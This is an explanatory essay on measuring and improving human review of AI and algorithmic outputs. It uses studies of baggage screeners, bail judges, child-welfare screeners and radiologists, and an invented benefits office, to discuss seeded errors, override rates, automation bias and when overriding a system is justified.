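When wrong outputs are rare, the official's criterion for flagging them may drift from the one the office wants. The introduction to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets of 40% or more among untrained people, up to 30% among radiologists and up to 95% among baggage screeners.

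*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for a target that was present in about half of the images and then for one present in 30% or fewer, most often 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. The analysis did not find that professionals were less affected than novices.

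Some of this is sensible, since under the formula for β\* a reviewer should also demand more evidence as wrong outputs become rarer. But the formula also includes the costs of errors, and an airport that considers a missed bomb thousands of times worse than a needless bag search does not want its screeners to relax because bombs are rare. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there.

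If a developer improves a system so that 2% of its outputs are wrong instead of 20%, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Fewer errors will still get past review in total, but an office that measured its officials' hit rate with the old system can't assume that rate holds for the new one.

Two things make it hard to say how strongly this applies to benefit claims. Caruso and colleagues found that small studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that journals published the striking results and not the others. Reading a file is also quite different from scanning a suitcase. In some experiments, people who classified items one at a time without learning whether they were right did the opposite and began to see the rare category where it wasn't present. Officials who seldom hear how their cases turned out might shift in either direction.

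In the meta-analysis, the shift towards missing rare targets was larger when people were told the result after every decision, presumably because this feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Feedback at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six results on it came from one publication.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's hit rate is to place known wrong outputs among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this routinely with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the machine shows that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that under EU rules many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum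 hit rate for remedial training and a test they must pass before returning to work.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted threats. That figure may overstate their ability to catch real ones, because a screener who has learned to recognise fake-looking images will score well and might still miss a real gun. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the test images, and about a third contained a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with the threat in a bag.

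A benefits office could avoid this by using real past claims whose true status a full investigation had established. It would attach a wrong output to each claim and put it in the official's queue, making sure that nobody's payment depended on the result. Invented files are riskier because officials would soon notice repeated details, such as every test claimant having the same employer.

How many seeded errors the office needs depends on how precise an answer it wants. For a proportion p and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

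n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The required sample is largest when p = 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the office then needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 seeded errors. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 384. Twenty would give a margin of about 22 points, which is barely enough to distinguish a good reviewer from someone tossing a coin. If 96 seeded errors are spread over ten officials, the office learns something about the team but very little about any one official.

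The office also needs about as many outputs that are known to be right, because d′ can't be calculated from the hit rate alone. An official who overturns everything, for example, catches every seeded error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or omissions. The result is worrying, but without a false alarm rate we can't tell whether the physicians couldn't recognise the errors or were reluctant to change a draft.

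Small tests are also a problem because an official may catch every error. If they catch 10 out of 10, H is 100% and Φ⁻¹(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the office added 96 incorrect claims to its 9,330 unflagged ones, the share of incorrect claims would rise from 0.2% to 1.2%, and officials might catch more of them simply because they were less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, observed this in a search task. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays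 that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there.

This helps an office that plans to seed errors permanently, but if an office tests its officials for a month and then stops, the hit rate it measures will be too high. The benefit is also narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. If an office seeds only undeclared earnings, its officials may get better at noticing those but not other errors.

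### Second reviews and later outcomes

An office that doesn't want to plant errors can ask a second official to review a sample of the same claims. The second review has to be blind, meaning the second official sees neither the system's output nor the first official's decision. Otherwise, whatever influenced the first decision can also influence the second.

Agreement between the two officials is evidence that they are right, but not proof. If both have a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 65% of the 670 flagged claims, and 92% of those shared decisions will be right. On the other 8%, about 34 claims, both officials will be wrong and nobody will notice. The real number would probably be higher, since a file that confuses one official tends to confuse the other. A more senior official or a full investigation can settle the disagreements,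 but the office should also send some of the agreed cases for the same check.

An office can also wait for appeals, new documents and later investigations, which may show at little extra cost whether a decision was right. But these records reveal some kinds of mistake more often than others. A claimant whose payment the office wrongly stopped has good reason to appeal, while one it wrongly paid will probably keep quiet. An office that relied on appeals would conclude that its officials made only one kind of mistake, so it should follow up a random sample of all decisions, including uncontested ones.

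Every method needs a standard of correctness that is independent of the reviewer. DWP checked its model against its employees' decisions, but that method can't be used to check the employees, because it treats their decisions as correct.

### Randomised trials

Seeded errors measure how well officials catch wrong outputs under present arrangements. To test a change, such as showing officials the reasons for a flag, an office can randomly assign some officials to work with the change and others without it, then compare their results. If the groups are large enough, random assignment will make them similar in experience and everything else, so a clear difference in results must come from the change.

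*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 48 participants. It describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said the AI was 96% accurate, but they made it right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and never in the last ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's.

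Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Since every output in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, 58% is also the hit rate. d′ can't be calculated for that block because there were no right outputs to reject by mistake. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

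Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. But the first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment. The AI was leading them away from answers they had got right on their own.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight, which are doing better than the AI alone or doing no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants fell short of the AI's 90%. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than people working unaided. An organisation that had not chosen a standard in advance could have called nearly any of these results a success.

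All participants in the trial encountered the failures in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also mismatched sound and picture, so they can't tell which change mattered more. The trial also differed from a clinic, where participants would have known more about each patient but been busier.

Trials need more cases than a simple measurement does. An office would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 60% to 70%. It would need more if a few officials reviewed most of them, because one person's decisions resemble each other.

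### Why override rates prove nothing on their own

Most offices have none of this information, but they can easily count how often officials override the system. The override rate alone doesn't reliably show whether officials judge the outputs independently or rubber-stamp them.

The official with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0 overturns 420 of the 670 flags, or 63%. A colleague who overturned 63% of flags at random, without opening a file, would have the same override rate. But the colleague would overturn about 307 wrong flags and 113 right ones, and the office would get 316 claims wrong instead of 172. An override rate of 5% would be alarming in this office, where 73% of flags are wrong. If 95% of the flags were right, the same rate could mean that the official had overturned every wrong flag and no right ones, or that they had overturned only right flags and missed every error.

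Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation or a way to explore alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

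The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a plain recommendation. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no difference in criterion.

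The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, and a hit meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI mistake, so the result can't be applied directly to officials who review flags. Studies also define hits differently. In research on checking faces against photographs, for example, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* counts a correct match as a hit while other work counts a correct mismatch, which reverses the sign of the criterion. Still, Benk and Miller's experiment shows why an office should record the two kinds of error separately. If its officials began to refuse more correct claims and pay fewer incorrect ones, overall accuracy might stay the same even though more claimants were wrongly refused.

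### Checklists or tests

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to assess compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has had suitable training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. For empirical evidence, the auditor could watch reviewers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

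An organisation can fill in a checklist cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But the benefits office could tick every box even if its officials caught only a quarter of the wrong flags. The list can also keep growing, because there is no natural limit to how specific it should be about a reviewer's skills or the length of a shift.

Tests show whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, but they cost more than checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that tests require people who know how to design studies, and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat them after every software update or change of staff. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but offices with perfect paperwork would never have to take a test, and they may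 be the ones that most need it.

In a Parliament Magazine article written while the AI Act was still a proposal, the author wanted the law to acknowledge that human oversight can't always be made to work, and to require randomised trials as part of the assessment a high-risk system must pass. The author argued that if reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in its current form. The article cites the author's own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

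Some tests would have no agreed correct answers. Whether a claimant declared all their earnings is a matter of fact, but whether a system ranked job applicants fairly depends on which definition of fairness the tester adopts, and no system can satisfy every definition at once. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the true outcome is unsettled for many oversight tasks, and that for now expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. The lack of agreed answers is a good reason not to demand a single hit rate for every use of AI, but a much weaker reason not to test officials on claims where the facts are known.

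The other objection is the amount of work, which is hardest on small organisations. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing 96 wrong flags and 96 right ones would take 48 hours of officials' time, plus the work of establishing the truth about each claim. A national benefits agency could spare that time every year, but a firm that uses AI to help fill six jobs a year could not, and it would have too few cases to learn much anyway. Yet Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that vague rules also hurt small firms, because they can't tell whether they comply. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement might pass, and an organisation could justify its choices after the fact.

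The company that sells the system could do part of this testing by running one large trial for all its customers, much as it already tests the software's accuracy. But the trial would measure only how well the reviewers who took part catch errors, given their training and caseload. A benefits office that gave its officials half as much time per file would still have to test them with some seeded errors of its own.

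## The knowledge that makes an override right

An office can seed errors to measure how often its officials catch wrong outputs, but an official can't use that rate alone to decide what to do about a particular flag. The official has to judge how likely that flag is to be wrong and how much harm would come from accepting a wrong flag or overriding a correct one.

### The condition for a good override

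Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows about the case. Leaving a wrong output in place has a cost, C_leave, and overturning a right one has a cost, C_overturn. An override is the better choice if:

p × C_leave > (1 − p) × C_overturn

Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > C_overturn / (C_leave + C_overturn)

If overriding a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer should override whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist's decision in the same way. The radiologist should recommend treatment if the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative.

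In the invented benefits office, 73% of flags are wrong, so p is 73% before the official opens the file. Leaving a wrong flag in place means refusing a correct claim, and overturning a right flag means paying an incorrect one. If the two errors are equally bad, the official should overturn the flag unless the file contains evidence for it. If paying an incorrect claim is three times as bad as refusing a correct one, the threshold rises to 75%, and the official needs a little more evidence that the claim is correct to overturn the flag. If refusing a correct claim is three times as bad, perhaps because claimants would lose their homes, the threshold falls to 25%.

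A good override can still turn out wrong. An official who overturns ten flags, each with a 90% chance of being wrong, should expect to pay one incorrect claim. Whether an override meets the condition depends on what the official knew at the time, so an office needs to look at many overrides rather than one bad outcome to tell whether an official decides well.

### When the reviewer and the system disagree

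Reviewers consider an override when they disagree with the system, so they need to know who is usually right in those cases. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 760 | 190 |
| System wrong | 40 | 10 |

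If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 95% of the time judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, they would disagree in 230 cases. The system would be right in 190 of those, or 83%. If the system were right 99% of the time, they would disagree in 206 cases and the system would be right in 198, or 96%. A reviewer who overrode the system in every disagreement would lower the accuracy of the final decisions to 80%, the same as the reviewer's own.

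The same result follows from odds. The system's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the reviewer's are 4 to 1, so when they disagree the odds favour the system by 19/4, or 4.75 to 1. Disagreement alone therefore justifies an override only if leaving a wrong output in place is more than 4.75 times as bad as overturning a right one. With the 99% system, it would have to be almost 25 times as bad.

But these are averages, and a reviewer can be much more reliable on a particular case. Suppose the official phones the employer, and employers report earnings correctly 98% of the time. The official's odds of being right are now 49 to 1, compared with the system's 19 to 1, so when the two disagree after such a call, the system is right only about 28% of the time. The official doesn't need to be better than the system at guessing which claims are incorrect, because the official is relying on the employer's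 answer rather than a guess.

The system's reliability also varies from case to case. The benefits system is right on about 95% of all claims. An official who judged 80% of both flagged and unflagged claims correctly would disagree with it on 2,306 of the 10,000. The system would be right in 82% of those disagreements, but the rate would be only 8% for flagged claims (36 of 428) and 99% for unflagged ones (1,862 of 1,878). These figures support using a stricter criterion for overriding the system on unflagged claims than on flagged ones.

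Assuming that the reviewer's and the system's errors are independent is also optimistic, because both often rely on the same documents and make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If both are wrong in 40 of the 1,000 cases instead of 10, they disagree in only 170, and the 95%-accurate system is right in 160 of those, or 94%. To justify an override, a reviewer who is less accurate than the system therefore needs information the system lacks, or a specific reason to think the system mishandled the information it had.

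### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his famous example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A statistical table predicts that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should put the chance near zero. The broken leg is nearly decisive evidence, and the table doesn't include it.

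Meehl nevertheless concluded that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports two later meta-analyses that support him. The first, from 2000, covered 136 predictions. The rules were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46% of comparisons, and experts were that much better in fewer than 6%. In the second, from 2006, 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistics and 10% favoured the experts. The rules can be simple. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted parole violations in Illinois by counting how many of 21 favourable facts applied to each man. Of the men he expected to violate parole, 51% did. One prison psychiatrist equalled this and another managed 30%, although both could answer "uncertain", an option the points system lacked.

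Recht explains why this result is so consistent. Among people with identical recorded facts, predicting the more common outcome for everyone is right most often. An expert who predicts differently for some of them, without knowing anything else about them, can only lower the average accuracy. The statistical rule is better almost by definition, provided that the future resembles the past and everyone agrees to judge predictions by that measure.

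Experts can beat the rule by noticing real exceptions, such as a broken leg, but they also have to avoid seeing exceptions where there are none. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays Glotz goes to the cinema 900 times, and has a broken leg on two of the Fridays he stays at home. Always predicting that he will go is right 900 times, and allowing for the broken leg raises that to 902. Now suppose the predictor also expects him to stay at home on 50 other Fridays, because he looks tired or has essays to mark, but these signs have no bearing on whether he goes. He still goes on about 45 of those Fridays, so the predictor loses 45 correct predictions, gains 5, and ends up with 862.

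A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Few of the unusual details in a case file are like that, but nearly every file has some, so a reviewer who wants a reason to depart from the output can usually find one. For a benefits official, a letter proving that a job ended in March is close to a broken leg, while the feeling that a claimant sounded honest on the phone is weak evidence, much more like Glotz looking tired.

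### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

American bail judges provide some of the best evidence that professionals see too many exceptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

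It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court having assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that each saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used those judges' results to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every judge had done the same. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely more lenient would not appear less accurate.

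About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have achieved, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this share is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues later published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same 90% figure.

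The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to explain it, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues. They had no more experience, and neither their politics nor a law degree set them apart. Police work was the only background that made a significant difference, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

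The judges usually made up their minds before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they all received the same kind of report, which included facts that the algorithm did not use. The better judges differed from the weaker ones in which of those facts they used. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted.

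The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, but misconduct did not detectably fall. The earlier defendant's arrest was almost no help in judging the next defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls the evidence on what the better judges did suggestive, because the sample included only 62 judges.

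Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify how good each judge was, so a court would have difficulty letting only its best judges override the algorithm. They suggest teaching judges which additional facts are relevant, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This would be easier to defend than ranking the judges, although the study did not test whether it works.

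One objection to all such comparisons is that judges may have aims other than accurate prediction. Bail law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were almost the same when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by how much it harms society. Other courts have wider discretion. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Virginia's risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but judges avoided some of that harm by systematically departing from it. A judge can accept that a young offender is more likely to reoffend and still regard youth as a reason for leniency. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyses early data from a randomised trial of another bail tool, suggests that the tool's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. A reviewer may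 be right to override a recommendation based on an accurate prediction if the recommendation gives the wrong weight to the harm of detention.

Reviewers can also weigh the consequences of a decision badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that releasing someone against the algorithm's advice had become riskier for the judge.

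### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

Reviewers do better when the original records can expose the system's mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where employees decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in each report from 1 to 20. Because of a technical fault, some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history, so employees sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports.

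Employees often made the right decision despite a wrong score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated reports in the first group led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

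The employees were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated noticeably fewer of the reports with inflated scores only at the top of the scale, where the tool labelled reports as mandatory to investigate and employees needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. They investigated 66% of all the reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Requiring approval may have made it harder to act on a correct suspicion, although the study can't separate this from the difficulty of spotting the error.

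De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the employees' success partly to their continued access to the call and the county's records, where the family history was still correct. The employees had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. The tool displayed only a score. Showing the reasons for the score might have revealed the fault, but it might also have led employees to think they didn't need to open the records.

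The faulty scores were not part of an experiment, and many were only slightly wrong. The recalculated score is also a prediction, and although it is better informed, it could itself be wrong about a family. Still, the employees had correct information that never reached the system, which is what a weaker predictor needs according to the disagreement calculation. The benefits official would be in the same position if the system lacked a payslip that was in the file and counted the earnings as zero.

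### Reviewers who see what the system sees

In a 2025 study of a German savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, the bankers had no such advantage. Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained an AI on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

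The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so the bankers were exercising their own judgement. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy, but the result is roughly what we would expect from Recht's argument when people have no additional information.

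In a second stage, the bankers' involvement did affect people visiting the bank, who were more likely to follow investment advice if they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI than if it came from the AI alone. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was because they found a human source emotionally reassuring, not because they expected better advice. Customers in the field experiment earned more as a result, but the reassurance would also make bad advice more persuasive. A claimant who hears that an official has checked the system's decision may be less willing to appeal, even if the check added nothing.

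Research on other tasks also gives little reason to expect that adding a person will improve a decision. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. AI can still help people, though. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment in which people made better predictions with algorithmic recommendations than without them, but remained significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Whether an organisation would reasonably call that a success depends on whether it was replacing unaided people or the algorithm.

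### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who has useful information of their own must still combine it correctly with the system's output. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists always had the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The researchers measured correctness against the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

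The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but made those who had been highly confident that a condition was absent less accurate. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

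The researchers identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a shadow worries a radiologist and the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow, the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows.

The benefits official can make the second mistake too. Suppose the system flags claims largely because of unexplained bank deposits, and the official finds one in a flagged file. Such deposits are three times as common among incorrect claims as among correct ones, so the official multiplies the odds for a flagged claim, 18 to 49, by three. That gives 54 to 49, or a 52% chance that the claim is incorrect. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the official lets the flag stand. But if nearly every flagged claim has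 an unexplained deposit, finding one hardly changes the odds. The chance is still about 27%, and the official should have overturned the flag.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that people who misjudge how far an AI's information overlaps with their own can do worse with an informative AI than with no AI. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly could never do worse by seeing an additional prediction, because they could give it no weight. The official can guard against this error by finding out what information the system uses before treating a document as new evidence.

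The AI in the radiology experiment used a method published in 2019, and a current system might be accurate enough to change the balance. A newer study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), shows how practising radiologists' reliance on AI develops, though it can't settle that question. It followed 389 radiologists in one American health system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, with an AI that the health system introduced between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year, and 12% by the second.

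The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Follow-up scans don't resolve the question. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was now no clot. The original diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have worked. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and they were probably not typical.

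Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Those who did so moderately often accepted 91% of the clots it reported, while those who did so rarely and those who did so most often both accepted 81%. The researchers think the radiologists who rarely checked the alerts this way were bypassing the AI, and those who did so most often were scrutinising it. If so, the two groups overrode the AI equally often but reviewed its output very differently.

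### When the system is better at the task

A more accurate system leaves less for a reviewer to correct. A system that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides 30 of those outputs will do more harm than good, because at most ten of the 30 can be wrong, and at least 15 would have to be for the reviewer to break even.

But a person who is less accurate than the system can still have useful knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the result of combining each radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction in the best possible way. The AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks cases, rose from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88. The radiologists' judgement could therefore improve on the AI's prediction, even though most of them were less accurate than the AI. They didn't achieve this improvement when they looked at the prediction and decided for themselves.

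One response is to divide the cases. Based on how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. Many more cases would benefit from a radiologist seeing the prediction if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence properly. A benefits office could let the system pass routine claims and send uncertain ones to an official who doesn't see its score. It would need to test this on its own claims, since the best division depends on how good the people and the system are, and on what the people's time costs.

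Another option is to give the reviewer a narrower job than predicting afresh whether a claim is incorrect. The official could check that the system has the right person and complete records, and that it was built to assess that kind of claim. They could also look for decisive facts that were unavailable to the system. For each override, the official would name the fact, say how they verified it and note whether the system already had it. The office could then compare the outcomes of overrides made for different reasons and learn which supposedly decisive facts really justified an override.

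This job will change as systems become able to process more kinds of information. Recht points out that Meehl's comparison applied only to data that a machine could process, and that language models can now process detailed health records. A benefits system that once used only database fields could soon process the employer's letter as well. Reading the letter would then no longer give the official an advantage, but the official could still phone the employer and ask whether it was genuine.

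### Outputs that someone can check another way

A reviewer doesn't have to be good at a task if there is a separate way to check the answer. A programmer can run tests on code they could not have written. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, can verify a proof that its reader would never have found. In these cases the calculation for an 80% reviewer and a 99% system no longer applies, because the reviewer relies on the check instead of their own opinion.

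Some outputs are much easier to check in this way than others.

| Output | What could show that it is wrong | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | Tests, within minutes | Errors on inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof | A proof checker, often within minutes | Whether the statement proved is the one that matters |
| Flag on a benefit claim | Payslips or a call to the employer, within days | Earnings that nobody recorded |
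| Bail recommendation | A missed court date or new arrest, within months | What a detained person would have done |
| Ranking of job applicants | Performance at work, after a year or more | How rejected applicants would have performed |

Checks of this kind still require competence. Suppose the benefits office asks an AI to write a program that calculates payments. An official could test it on 200 past claims whose correct amounts are known, but would have to think to include awkward ones, such as a claimant whose child turned 18 in the middle of the month. If the AI writes the tests as well as the program, it may make the same mistake about a rule in both, and the program will pass. The reader of a formal proof mainly has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

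Predictions about people are harder to review. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, which concern a fact that someone could in principle find out now, from prognostic tasks, which concern the future. People can usually tell when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but they are much less reliable at predicting which defendants will appear in court or which students will succeed, and studying the file more carefully will not remove the uncertainty.

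The missing outcomes also make it hard for reviewers to learn from experience. A recruiter who rejects an applicant the system recommended will probably never hear how that person did elsewhere. The recruiter sees only the people they hired, and some of those will do well and seem to confirm the recruiter's judgment. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. A manager would struggle to notice this pattern from their own few hires.

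An employer could fill part of this gap by hiring a few applicants at random from those near the cut-off and comparing how all the hires did a year later. A court can't ethically detain people at random to test its judges, and would hesitate to release them at random. In the bail study, lenient judges supplied the missing evidence by releasing defendants whom their colleagues would have detained.

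## Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the habit of following an automated output too readily. For example, an official may stop a payment because the benefits system flagged it, even though the official knows that 73% of the system's flags are wrong and the file contains a payslip that disproves this one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's output even when following it would give a better result. Reviewers are prone to both, so an office that warns its officials against one risks encouraging the other.

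### Errors of commission and omission

A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when the official stops the payment despite the payslip. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when an official who also checks unflagged claims overlooks undeclared earnings on a bank statement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors. They describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means looking at the output instead of the evidence.

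Mosier and her colleague Linda Skitka studied these errors in flight simulations in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its danger zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

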